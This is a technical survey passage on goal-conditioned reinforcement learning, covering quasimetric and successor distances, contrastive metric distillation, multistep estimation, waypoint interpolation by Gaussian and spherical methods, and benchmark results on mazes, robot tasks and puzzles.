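$$\sup_{\delta\in R_\tau(s)}\langle-\nabla_s d(s,g),\,\delta\rangle=\tau.$$

The best achievable displacement must reduce the estimated distance by exactly the time it takes. If the agent can move equally fast in all directions, R_τ(s) is a ball of radius τ and the condition becomes the Eikonal equation again. A separate condition requires that the estimated distance doesn't fall in the direction into a wall. ReQRL estimates both the achievable displacements and the walls from recorded transitions.

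The condition approximates the distance as linear over the time τ, and the wall condition assumes the agent can move equally well in every direction. Despite these approximations, ReQRL largely outperformed both QRL and the Eikonal method on OGBench. ReQRL still assumes deterministic dynamics.

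## Distances when outcomes are random

If an action can fail, the time T that an agent takes to reach its goal is random, and there is more than one way to turn it into a distance. The shortest possible time is too optimistic because it ignores how often an action fails. The expected time is too pessimistic because it is infinite whenever the agent might never arrive. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed the successor distance, which is based on the average of γ^T instead of T. A trip that never ends adds zero to this average, so the distance is finite as long as the agent has some chance of arriving.

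### The successor distance

The definition uses the discounted occupancy p^π(g | s), the chance that an agent starting in s is at g at a random future moment. Under a policy π, the successor distance is

$$d^{\pi}(s,g)=\log p^{\pi}(g\mid g)-\log p^{\pi}(g\mid s).$$

The optimal successor distance d*(s, g) is the smallest value that any policy achieves. An agent at g may leave, so p(g | g) can be less than 1. Including p(g | g) in the formula makes the distance from g to itself zero.

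The link to arrival times takes one step. Before time T, the agent isn't at g, so those moments add nothing to the occupancy. From T onward, its future looks like that of an agent that started at g, except that every moment counts for γ^T times as much. Therefore p^π(g | s) = E[γ^T] p^π(g | g), and

$$d^{\pi}(s,g)=-\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

E[γ^T] is also the value of an agent that earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, so d* is −log V*. This is the temporal distance of Park and colleagues in different units, and taking logarithms to base 1/γ converts it to steps. For the agent that keeps circling the one-way loop with a discount of 0.5, each extra step to the goal halves the occupancy, so the base-2 distance equals the number of steps.

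To prove the triangle inequality, suppose an agent first heads for a third state w in the best way, then switches to the best policy for g. It takes T₁ steps to reach w and T₂ more to reach g. What happens after w doesn't depend on how long the agent took to get there, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_1+T_2}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_1}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_2}\big].$$

The best policy for g does at least as well as this detour. If the agent passes through g before w, it arrives sooner, which only helps. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives d*(s, g) ≤ d*(s, w) + d*(w, g). Myers and colleagues prove this for discrete states. The distance is infinite if g can't be reached from s.

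The lowest expected time to reach a goal satisfies the triangle inequality even in random environments, although the paper presents this property as one that earlier definitions lacked there. The problem with expected time is that it easily becomes infinite.

In random environments the triangle inequality can be loose. In one example, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and both lead to state 4. With a discount of 0.5, the distance from state 1 to state 4 is 2. The distance from state 1 to state 2 is also 2, because the agent gets there in one step only half the time. State 2 is one step from state 4, so going through state 2 gives an upper bound of 3, and the same is true of state 3. No chain of waypoints gives the true distance, because the agent isn't certain to pass through either state 2 or state 3.

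### A gamble and a certain arrival

The table compares three ways of getting to a goal when the discount is 0.5.

| Option | Shortest time | Expected time | E[γ^T] | Successor distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after exactly two steps | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Arrives after one step half the time, otherwise never | 1 | infinite | 0.25 | 2 |
| Works half the time on each step, with unlimited retries | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.58 |

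The certain arrival and the one-shot gamble have the same successor distance, although the expected time to reach the goal is two steps for the certain arrival and infinite for the gamble. An agent that minimises this distance therefore has no reason to prefer either one.

The option with retries has the same expected time as the certain arrival but a shorter successor distance. In general, arrival times that vary give a shorter distance than a fixed arrival time with the same average, because arriving one step early raises γ^T by more than arriving one step late lowers it.

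The discount determines how much a risk adds to the distance. Halving the chance of arrival adds one step at a discount of 0.5 and about 138 steps at 0.995, a common setting for long mazes. At 0.995, the agent would take a guaranteed route of up to 139 steps over a one-step gamble that succeeds half the time. The distance leaves out what happens when the agent fails, so this choice doesn't reflect a preference for safety. For a robot, stopping short of the goal and falling down the stairs both add zero to E[γ^T]. A designer who wants to distinguish these failures has to add a separate penalty or constraint.

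### From contrastive scores to distances

The best contrastive score is log p(g | s, a) − log p(g), and the unknown p(g) prevents anyone from reading it as a distance. Subtracting the score for s from the score for the goal itself removes p(g):

$$f^*(g,a,g)-f^*(s,a,g)=\log p(g\mid g,a)-\log p(g\mid s,a).$$

On the loop, the score falls by ln 2 with each extra step, so the differences are 0, ln 2, 2 ln 2 and 3 ln 2, which are the correct distances.

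Myers and colleagues built two versions of this, called contrastive metric distillation (CMD). The two-step version trains an ordinary inner-product critic and then fits a quasimetric network to the differences between its scores. In the one-step version, the critic is c(g) − d(s, a, g), where d is a quasimetric network and c is a free function of the goal. Contrastive training fits both, and the agent then uses only d.

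The first test was a two-dimensional navigation task with four kinds of one-directional trajectory. Reaching some goals required joining pieces of different kinds of trajectory. CMD reached about 80% of goals, and the best earlier method reached about 50%. On the six AntMaze datasets from D4RL, the one-step version averaged 81%, compared with 69% for quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) and 67% for contrastive learning, all with small networks. Because the ant's physics are essentially deterministic, the AntMaze results support combining contrastive training with a quasimetric but don't show how well the distance handles randomness.

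CMD also doesn't find the optimal distance d*, which is defined as a minimum over policies. Contrastive training takes no such minimum. The occupancies come from recorded trajectories, so d describes the policy that generated them. For one fixed policy, the exact successor distance already obeys the triangle inequality, so enforcing it with a quasimetric network changes nothing. The network can help when estimates are imperfect or when the data mixes several policies, as in the navigation task.

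In the junction example from the discussion of contrastive critics, the recorded agent turned towards the goal at the left junction only 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.5, the distance to the goal under the data policy is −log₂ 0.025 ≈ 5.3 after going left and 3 after going right, even though an agent that went left and then turned towards the goal would reach it in two steps.

### Temporal metric distillation

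*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* adds constraints that push the data policy's distance towards the optimal one. The method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), starts with a contrastive loss that uses −d((s, a), g) as the score and trains the critic to identify the right state-action pair for each goal. A quasimetric gives zero distance from a state to itself, which determines the loss's goal-dependent offset, so c(g) is unnecessary.

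One encoder handles states and another handles state-action pairs, but both map into the same space, where a metric residual network measures distances. The network can therefore compute the distance from a state s to the pair (s, a), meaning "being in s and taking action a". Under the data policy this distance is −log π(a | s), so it is large for an action that the recorded agent rarely took. An agent that is free to choose can take any action immediately. TMD therefore trains the network towards

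$$d(s,(s,a))=0\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

a property called action invariance. Together with the triangle inequality, it gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g). The distance from a state can't exceed the distance after its best action, so the constraint does the work of the maximum over actions in Q-learning.

Under the data policy, the distance from the junction to the goal is 4.3, which is 3.3 from the junction to the rarely recorded turn plus 1 for the step after it. Action invariance sets the 3.3 to zero. The goal is then one step from the junction and two steps away for an agent that goes left, so the distance is shorter going left than going right.

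The triangle inequality would be enough if outcomes were certain. At the fork, however, it only gives an upper bound of 3 for a distance of 2, so TMD adds a constraint that averages over outcomes:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)}=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big].$$

Both branches of the fork are one step from the goal, so the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the distance is 2, as it should be. The right-hand side averages the exponentials, not the distances. TMD trains towards this average with the loss exp(d − d′) − d, where d′ is the target distance computed from one sampled next state. The loss is smallest when e^(−d) equals the average of e^(−d′). Squared error and cross-entropy on the exponentials have the same minimum, but their gradients vanish at long distances. In a maze with random teleporters, success fell from 29% to 16% with squared error and to 15% with cross-entropy.

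Repeatedly applying the constraints to the data policy's distance provably leads to the optimal successor distance if the data policy tries every action in every state. In theory, the weight of the contrastive loss should fade to zero during training, but the researchers kept it constant and balanced the loss against the constraints according to how much randomness and recombination they expected in a task. The trained distance is therefore a compromise between the data policy's distance and the optimal one, and the proof doesn't cover it.

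TMD was tested on 16 OGBench datasets and had the highest success rate on ten. The table shows some of the results in percent. "Short trajectories" means the agent has to join recorded pieces to reach its goals, and teleporters send it to a random exit.

| Dataset | TMD | CMD | Contrastive | QRL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, teleporters, short trajectories | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
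| Ant, teleporters, exploratory data | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Ant, large maze, short trajectories | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Humanoid, large maze, short trajectories | 23.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Ant, giant maze, camera images | 40.1 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Robot arm, several objects, noisy data | 19.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 26.4 |

TMD's advantage is clearest on mazes with short trajectories. On the point maze with teleporters, it did much worse than GCIVL, a bootstrapped method with no geometric structure, and slightly worse than plain imitation, which scored 31.5%. This maze should suit TMD best, since it requires both recombination and a distance that accounts for randomness, and TMD did beat QRL and contrastive learning there by a wide margin.

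The ant's 49.6% on exploratory data is also hard to interpret, because TMD reached only 0.9% of its goals from the same kind of data in a maze of the same size without teleporters. Handling randomness well can't explain why a random maze was so much easier than a deterministic one. The teleporters probably help by carrying the ant across the maze.

On the point maze, TMD's success rate fell from 29% to 18.5% without the averaging constraint, 13% without action invariance and 10% without the contrastive loss. The constraints don't make up for losing the contrastive estimate of the data policy's distance.

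### Multistep quasimetric estimation

A one-step constraint passes information back slowly. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, the estimate at the start depends on a chain of 1,000 others, each with its own error. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the chain. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), keeps the quasimetric network and action invariance but has no contrastive loss. It picks a state w that the recorded agent reached k steps later and trains towards

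$$e^{-d((s,a),g)}=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(w,g)}\big].$$

On most tasks, k is 1 for a fifth of the samples and is otherwise drawn from a geometric distribution with a mean of about 20. The state w never lies beyond the goal sampled from the same trajectory. If w is that goal, its distance to the goal is zero, so the target is the recorded number of steps. Although w is called a waypoint, it serves only as a training target, and the agent never heads for it.

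Longer jumps make the estimate depend partly on the data policy again. In the junction example, a two-step jump after going left lands mostly on states where the recorded agent had turned away from the goal, which raises the estimate back towards 5.3, while the triangle inequality and action invariance lower it towards 2. MQE's theorem is therefore weaker than TMD's. For a finite table with full coverage, it guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the data policy for every start and goal.

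On a giant humanoid maze with short trajectories, MQE succeeded 26.5% of the time with its mixture of jumps, 22% with geometric jumps alone, 2% with jumps of exactly 50 steps, and never with single steps. On the same maze, it succeeded at most 11% of the time with any alternative to its action-invariance loss. That loss is (e^(−d) − 1)², where d is the distance from s to (s, a). It penalizes small violations lightly, whereas a plain squared penalty tended to collapse all the embeddings to zero.

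Zheng and colleagues tested MQE on 19 datasets, including a new "colossal" ant maze that takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. In the table, HIQL adds a high-level policy that picks intermediate goals, and GCIQL is a version of GCIVL that also scores actions.

| Dataset | MQE | TMD | HIQL | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, colossal maze, short trajectories | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short trajectories | 26.5 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
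| Robot arm, several objects | 76.8 | 21.9 | 38.2 | 51.3 |
| Robot arm, button puzzle | 18.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 25.7 |
| Robot arm, button puzzle, camera images | 17.9 | 9.8 | 60.1 | 16.2 |
| Robot arm, two cubes, camera images | 25.9 | 14.2 | 59.4 | 21.6 |
| Average of all 19 | 36.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 11.8 |

The structure helped most on long routes through mazes. The ordinary bootstrapped critic did better on the button puzzle, where pressing one button also changes its neighbours. HIQL also beat MQE on four of the five manipulation datasets with camera images, sometimes by a factor of two or three.

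The researchers also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single tasks, then gave it images of goals that required several tasks in a row. MQE moved one object to its place in 12 of 15 trials, two objects in 10, three in 4 and four in 2. The best of the three other methods succeeded in 10, 6, 1 and 0 trials. MQE also opened a drawer and put an object inside in 5 of 15 trials, compared with 1 for the next best method. The samples are small, but the order of the methods is consistent.

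None of the 19 datasets has teleporters, so they test MQE's handling of distance but not of random outcomes. Newer methods outperform MQE on mazes without randomness. ReQRL, the deterministic quasimetric method of Yamada and colleagues, scored higher on all six maze datasets that appear in both evaluations, including the giant humanoid maze, where it reached 79% and MQE reached 26.5%. ReQRL also uses a separate policy to pick intermediate goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of distance.

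Zemtsov and colleagues measured the effect of randomness more directly, by comparing two ant mazes that are identical except that one has teleporters. With short trajectories, adding teleporters cut HIQL's success rate from 65% to 38% and that of the multistep method of Ahn and colleagues from 87% to 38%. The success rate of Zemtsov and colleagues' own agent fell only from 56% to 50%. This agent uses a plain inner product, which does not enforce the triangle inequality, but it learns the average effect of each action instead of relying on a single recorded outcome. With longer trajectories, this advantage disappeared, and teleporters cut all three agents' success rates by about half.

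## Finding waypoints by interpolation

Several of the agents that did well on long mazes reach a distant goal by heading for intermediate states, or waypoints. These agents usually need a second trained network or a search through a graph of stored states to propose waypoints. If the embeddings are arranged so that a waypoint's embedding lies between those of the current state and the goal, a short calculation can replace the network or the search.

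Accurate distances between embeddings aren't enough to find waypoints by interpolation, because the vector halfway between two embeddings may not be the embedding of any state, let alone of a state on the way from one to the other.

### A Gaussian between two endpoints

Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, worked out conditions under which the calculation is valid. They use one encoder ψ for all states and a learned matrix A, where Aψ(s) predicts the embedding of a later state. Contrastive training fits both, with −½‖Aψ(s) − ψ(g)‖² as the score. Since A acts only on the starting state, the score can differ between the way there and the way back. The analysis makes two assumptions:

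1. Across the dataset, the embeddings form a Gaussian cloud around the origin, with the same variance c in every dimension.
2. Training has reached its optimum, so the exponential of the score is proportional to the probability ratio p(g | s)/p(g).

The first assumption has some theoretical support. Contrastive training pushes embeddings apart while the researchers cap the embeddings' average squared length, and the most spread-out (highest-entropy) distribution under such a cap is a Gaussian.

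The waypoint formula then follows in three steps:

1. Multiplying the ratio by the Gaussian for p(g) gives the distribution of later embeddings for an agent that starts in s. It is a Gaussian with mean (c/(c + 1))Aψ(s).
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of passing through w on the way from s to g is proportional to p(w | s) p(g | w).
3. Both factors are Gaussian functions of w's embedding, so their product is too. Its mean μ and covariance Σ are

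$$\mu=\Sigma\big(A\psi(s)+A^\top\psi(g)\big),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{c}{c+1}A^\top A+\frac{c+1}{c}I.$$

The mean is a linear function of the two endpoint embeddings. If A is the identity and c is very large, the mean is their midpoint, which is 0.5 times their sum. A smaller c moves it towards the origin, so for c = 1 it is 0.4 times the sum. The agent places several waypoints at once by solving a system of linear equations that links each waypoint to its two neighbours. In the simplest case, the solution spaces them evenly along a straight line.

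A waypoint here is a state that the recorded trajectories probably passed through between s and g. It need not be on the shortest route.

The clearest test used a two-dimensional maze. A simple controller that steers straight at its target reached only 18% of the most difficult goals on its own, but 84% when it followed a series of inferred waypoints. Interpolating between embeddings from VIP, a method that trains embeddings to encode temporal distance, didn't help. In two further tests, Eysenbach and colleagues used the first and last moments of recorded robot-hand demonstrations (opening a door and using a hammer) to infer the states in between. The contrastive embeddings gave smaller errors than VIP or interpolation between the raw observations. These tests measured only prediction, and no robot followed the waypoints.

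The formula produces a vector, so the researchers look up the observed state with the nearest embedding. The resulting plan contains only observed states, but the lookup can hide that a computed vector was far from all of their embeddings.

### Interpolation on a sphere

Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, built a complete agent around this idea. Their method, C-Slerp, learns its embeddings and its policy together, from experience that it collects itself. Every embedding has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. In place of a Gaussian cloud, the analysis assumes that embeddings cover the sphere evenly. Training fits two scores:

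$$f_H(s,g)=\psi(s)^\top R\,\psi(g),\qquad f_L(s,a,g)=\varphi(s,a)^\top\psi(g).$$

The first score is used to place the waypoints and the second to train the actor. R is a learned rotation, and Rᵀψ(s) predicts the direction of the embedding one stage later, where a stage is a random number of steps drawn from the usual geometric distribution. Without R, the first score between two states would be the same in both directions.

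To place K waypoints, C-Slerp maximises the sum of f_H over consecutive pairs, from the current state through the waypoints to the goal. Without the rotation, each term is the cosine of the angle between two neighbours. Suppose the current state and the goal are 90 degrees apart. A single waypoint at 45 degrees gives a sum of 2 cos 45° ≈ 1.41, while one at 30 degrees gives only cos 30° + cos 60° ≈ 1.37. The best single waypoint is at 45 degrees, and the best two are at 30 and 60 degrees. In general, the waypoints are evenly spaced along the shortest arc. The formula for a point a fraction t of the way along an arc of angle θ is called spherical linear interpolation, or slerp:

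$$\mathrm{slerp}(u,v,t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)\,u+\sin(t\theta)\,v}{\sin\theta}.$$

For endpoints (1, 0) and (0, 1), the waypoint at 30 degrees is (0.87, 0.5). The straight-line midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71, so it lies inside the unit sphere.

With the rotation, the agent turns the goal back by K + 1 stages, interpolates, and then turns the i-th waypoint forward by i stages:

$$\mu_i=(R^\top)^i\,\mathrm{slerp}\!\left(\psi(s),\,R^{K+1}\psi(g),\,\tfrac{i}{K+1}\right).$$

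The one-way loop shows why this helps. Suppose A, B, C and D are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle, and Rᵀ turns every vector by 90 degrees, taking each state to the next. To find one waypoint from A to C, we turn C back by two stages, which gives A. Interpolating between A and A gives A again, and turning that forward by one stage gives B. The same steps from C to A give D. Both answers are correct, although each state has only one embedding. Without the rotation, we would be interpolating between A and C themselves, which are opposite each other on the circle, with two equally short arcs between them.

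The agent adds random noise to each waypoint and rescales the result to length 1, so its plans vary from one attempt to the next.

### How many waypoints, and which one to pursue

The sum that positions the waypoints can't also determine their number. Without the rotation, extra waypoints always increase it. In the 90-degree example, it rises from 0 with no waypoints to 1.41 with one and 2.60 with two. C-Slerp therefore uses a separate score. It turns the current state forward by K + 1 stages and compares the result with the goal:

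$$\ell_K(s,g)=\psi(s)^\top R^{K+1}\psi(g),\qquad p(K)\propto e^{\ell_K/\eta}.$$

The agent draws K from this distribution, with η = 0.1. For the trip from A to C on the loop, the scores for zero, one, two and three waypoints are 0, 1, 0 and −1, so the agent uses one waypoint more than 99.9% of the time. In the experiments, the maximum number of waypoints was three for building with cubes, four for most locomotion tasks and nine for the largest maze.

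The agent then chooses which waypoint to pursue, since the first may be closer than necessary and the last too hard to reach. For each waypoint and for the goal, the actor proposes an action a, and the agent computes the score φ(s, a)ᵀz, where z is the embedding of that waypoint or goal. The agent heads for the furthest candidate with a score of at least 0.4, or for the first waypoint if there is none. It replans every ten steps.

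The actor receives z as its input, so the learned space directly affects what the agent does. (*Direction-conditioned* policies, as in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead give the actor a direction in the learned space.)

### Towers and mazes

C-Slerp's twelve test tasks were all simulated. In six, a four-legged ant or a humanoid had to reach a position, mostly in mazes. In the other six, the agent had to arrange cubes into a structure. It received no demonstrations and no reward for intermediate progress. The tallest tower had eight cubes, which the agent moved by applying forces directly. With a gripper, the towers had three to five cubes.

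The comparison included ordinary contrastive learning, an actor-critic agent with hindsight relabelling, two methods that train a network to propose subgoals, and one that searches a graph of learned landmarks. C-Slerp had the highest success rate on most tasks and was the only method to succeed on every gripper tower. None of the others ever built the five-cube gripper tower. On the eight-cube task, two standard curiosity-based exploration methods found no successful states in a billion steps. C-Slerp had less of an advantage on shorter tasks. Ordinary contrastive learning was about as good at stacking two cubes, and several methods did about as well in the shorter locomotion tasks.

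Park and colleagues then fixed the number of waypoints. On the eight-cube tower, every fixed number led to little progress, and in a long ant maze, every fixed number ended with worse performance than the adaptive version. Adding more waypoints didn't consistently help. Always pursuing the waypoint at the same position in the plan also did worse than the adaptive rule. Among fixed positions, the first or second waypoint worked better for the tower, and the third or middle one worked better in the maze.

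The number of waypoints generally fell as the agent approached its goal. In one humanoid maze, the number rose again after the humanoid arrived, because it fell over and couldn't get up, leaving its torso too far from the target height. The number therefore seems to track the remaining distance rather than simply fall with time.

Without the rotation, the agent failed to learn the tasks the researchers tested. They attribute this to symmetry, but another possible cause is that ℓ_K is the same for every K when R is the identity, so the agent picks the number of waypoints at random. Fixed random rotations allowed some learning, but performance was unstable.

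Raising the discount factor of ordinary contrastive learning from 0.99 to 0.995 or 0.999, which makes it sample goals from further in the future, also didn't match the performance of using waypoints.

In another experiment, the agent practised in two ant mazes, each with a single goal at the far end. C-Slerp did best in both, and the only other methods to have any success were ordinary contrastive learning and the landmark method. Contrastive agents can explore towards a single goal without waypoints, so the planner seems to improve an ability they already have.

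These results cost a great deal of simulated experience, and the agents received exact positions and speeds. Camera images and real robots remain untested.

### Puzzles and the role of search

In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked whether a learned geometry could replace search in puzzles such as Rubik's Cube. Their solver uses the distances between embeddings directly, without interpolating. At each turn, it tries every legal move in an exact model of the puzzle, discards positions it has already visited, and moves to the remaining position whose embedding is nearest to the goal's.

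Ordinary contrastive training is poorly suited to some puzzles. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a maze, and each recorded game has different walls. The negative examples come from other games, so a network can distinguish them from the positive ones by the walls alone. One network reached almost 100% accuracy this way, but the distances between its embeddings were only weakly related to the number of moves between positions.

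The solution is to take several pairs from each game, so that some negative examples have the same walls as the positive ones. If X is a position, X⁺ a later position and C the fixed layout, the idealised version of this objective is a lower bound on

$$I(X;X^+)-I(X^+;C),$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training therefore favours features that help predict later positions and discourages features that only identify the layout. C-Slerp uses the same sampling scheme for its cube tasks.

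With the new embeddings, the solver could solve nearly every instance of four of the five puzzles without a search tree. It solved every Rubik's Cube in the test within 6,000 moves. The test cubes were scrambled with 1,000 random turns, although the training data contained only sequences of 21 turns. Solutions averaged 449 moves, compared with 1,830 for ordinary contrastive embeddings. That is still far more than the roughly 100 moves a beginner's method takes, and an optimal solution never needs more than 26.

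Adding search made the solutions shorter, but fewer cubes were solved. Best-first search keeps a tree of the positions found so far and always expands the one that looks closest to the goal. With a limit of 6,000 positions, it solved 63% of the cubes, in 57 moves on average. A variant that also counts the moves already made brought the average down to 29 but solved only 33%.

In Sokoban, the solver rarely succeeded without search. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a move that appears to bring the goal closer can make the puzzle unsolvable. On the Cube, any wrong turn can be undone. An imperfect geometry can therefore replace search more easily when mistakes are reversible. Even without a search tree, the solver needs to know exactly what each move does, and a robot usually doesn't know this.

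### Two equally short routes

Interpolation gives one answer for each pair of endpoints, which is a problem when there are two equally good routes. Suppose the agent can go around the four-state loop in either direction, with an obstacle in the middle. It can get from A to C through B or through D, but a point halfway between B and D could be inside the obstacle.

Eysenbach and colleagues' formula cannot represent this choice, because it gives a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If the four embeddings are the corners of a square, the midpoint between A and C is the centre, which is equally far from all four states. Looking up the nearest state then gives an arbitrary result, possibly A itself.

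The assumptions rule this case out, since they imply that the true distribution of waypoints has a single peak, but the assumptions can't hold exactly in an ordinary maze. If a smooth encoder maps a two-dimensional maze into a space with more dimensions, the embeddings form a surface, which can't fill the space as a Gaussian distribution does. Some midpoints will therefore lie off the surface. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how such errors affect the waypoints.

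C-Slerp has the same difficulty. Its derivation excludes endpoints exactly 180 degrees apart, where the shortest arc isn't unique, but smaller angles can also cause trouble. If the four states are evenly spaced around a globe at 45 degrees north, A and C are 90 degrees apart, and the shortest arc between them crosses the North Pole. The single waypoint is the pole, which is 45 degrees from every state and so no closer to B than to D. The actor was trained only on embeddings of real states, so it may not respond sensibly to the pole.

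C-Slerp's random noise and frequent replanning could break the tie. The noise moves the waypoint to one side, and replanning can then reinforce the choice, because once the agent is partway to B, the new arc passes on B's side of the pole. None of the twelve tasks isolates this situation. In the mazes, the researchers matched each waypoint to the nearest embedding of a real position, and these positions lay along the route to the goal. This is encouraging, but the nearest embedding always corresponds to a real position, even when it is far from the waypoint.

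Methods that choose among observed states avoid the averaging. The puzzle solver compares actual neighbouring positions, so two equally good moves only produce a tie. Similarly, Park and colleagues modified the landmark method in their comparison to use observed states instead of the centres of clusters of embeddings, because a centre might be unreachable.

A user's preference can also determine which route is chosen. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) extends the Gaussian method with a number from 0 (cautious) to 1 (risk-tolerant). Both the encoder and the matrix A depend on this number, so the same start and goal can produce either a detour around an obstacle or a direct path past it. This separates the routes if one is riskier, but if they are equally risky, the result is still a single Gaussian.

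Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, address this problem in HIQL, whose high-level policy samples waypoints from a Gaussian. They prove that the best mean for this Gaussian is a weighted average of the centres of the different routes. If two corridors have about equal weight, the average can fall in the wall between them. They replace the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms random noise through a series of reversible steps. A flow can put most of its probability in the two corridors, so most samples fall in one or the other.

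NFTR also uses the triangle inequality to check for detours. A separate quasimetric network gives each recorded waypoint w a slack,

$$\Delta(s,w,g)=d(s,w)+d(w,g)-d(s,g).$$

On the one-way loop, going from A to C through B has a slack of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and going through D has a slack of 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. During training, the high-level policy learns less from waypoints with more slack. At the random fork, where chance decides which of two states the agent passes through, both states have a slack of 1. The penalty therefore also reduces the weight of waypoints that the agent reached by luck.

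Slack can't solve the two-route problem, though. On the two-way loop, B and D both have a slack of zero. The check also applies only to recorded states during training, so it never examines the waypoints that the policy later proposes. The flow has to keep the routes apart, and it accounts for most of the improvement in these success rates, given in percent:

| Dataset | Gaussian | Flow | Flow, with distance network |
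|---|---|---|---|
| Point, teleporters | 11.7 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Point, teleporters, short trajectories | 26.7 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| Point, medium maze, short trajectories | 70.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| Ant, teleporters | 39.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 |
| Ant, teleporters, short trajectories | 31.3 | 40.2 | 44.0 |

For the point mazes with short trajectories, Bao and colleagues set the slack penalty to zero because that worked best, so the small gains in the last column there don't come from slack. The penalty mattered much more when a robot arm moved a single cube, where a moderate value raised success from 22% to 47%. In the giant ant maze with short trajectories and in the humanoid mazes, the multistep method of Ahn and colleagues did better than NFTR, even though it proposes waypoints from a Gaussian.

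## What it takes to reach a new goal

Waypoints help when a goal is far away, but a goal can also be new in other ways. An agent might learn from recorded trips through a maze shaped like a plus sign, with four corridors of 20 steps each that meet at a crossing. For this agent, "generalizing to new goals" can mean four things.

A combination of state and goal can be missing from the training data. For example, a recorded trip might run from the west end to the east end, but hindsight relabelling might never pick the east end as the goal for the trip's first state. A factorized critic can still score the pair by combining its code for the west end with its code for the east end, but the score relies on an assumption such as low rank, as in matrix completion.

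The goal itself can be new. Suppose training used every other step of the east corridor as a goal, and the user now asks for a step in between. A smooth encoder, which turns similar inputs into similar vectors, gives the new goal a vector between those of its neighbours. This works if places with similar inputs are also close in travel time. It can fail at a thin wall, where two spots on either side have almost the same coordinates but can be a long walk apart.

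A new goal can be further away than any goal in training. For example, the agent may have practised only goals up to 10 steps away, while the trip from the west end to the east end takes 40. The triangle inequality keeps the estimate for the long trip from exceeding the sum of the estimates for the short trips that make it up.

Finally, the agent may have no single recording that leads to the goal. Suppose the recordings contain trips from west to north and from south to east. A trip from west to east is no longer than these, but the agent has to switch from one recording to the other at the crossing. The triangle inequality helps here too. If the crossing is 20 steps away and the goal is 20 steps beyond it, the goal is at most 40 steps away. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) calls this exact stitching when the two recordings share a state, and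 generalized stitching when they only come close to each other. Generalized stitching also needs smooth encoders, which give nearly identical states nearly identical codes.

All of these arguments concern the critic. A separate actor network also has to produce the right action for a state and goal it may never have been trained on together, and the critic's geometry doesn't guarantee that. Training the actor on random pairs of states and goals helps, because the critic then scores its actions for many pairs that no recorded trajectory connects. An imitation term can work against this by favouring recorded actions over those the critic scores higher.

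In *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL*, Daval, Peri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in one room of a grid world and tested it in four others that were identical except for their coordinates. The hierarchical method HIQL failed in the new rooms. It solved all of them once the researchers added an encoder that gives similar codes to state-goal pairs when the same short sequence of actions leads from the state to the goal. A goal two steps to the left therefore gets a similar code in every room. The encoder takes the state and goal together, so it isn't part of a factorized critic. It also trained on all five rooms, while the policy trained in only one. With 20 rooms and a policy trained in four, the encoder raised the number of new rooms solved from 8 to 12 out of 16.

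### Planning invariance and horizon generalization

When is practice on nearby goals enough for distant ones? Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, answer this with a property called planning invariance. Suppose a planner takes the state s and the goal g and returns a waypoint w. A policy is invariant to that planner if

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s,w),\qquad w=\mathrm{PLAN}(s,g).$$

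Such an agent gains nothing from planning, because it already acts as if it were heading for the waypoint. (C-Slerp, by contrast, gets much of its performance from explicit waypoints.)

The planner in their theorem picks the w that minimises d(s, w) + d(w, g). Leaving aside the trivial answers s and g, this is a state on a shortest route. Let d(s, a, g) be the distance to g for an agent that starts with action a. A policy that always picks the action with the smallest distance can then be invariant, for the following reason:

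1. Suppose a is the best action for reaching w, so d(s, a, w) = d(s, w).
2. By the triangle inequality, d(s, a, g) ≤ d(s, a, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g).
3. No action can beat d(s, g), so a is also a best action for reaching g.

If two routes are equally short, the planner might pick a waypoint on one while the policy takes the other. The policy is then still optimal but not strictly invariant, so the theorem proves only that an invariant policy exists.

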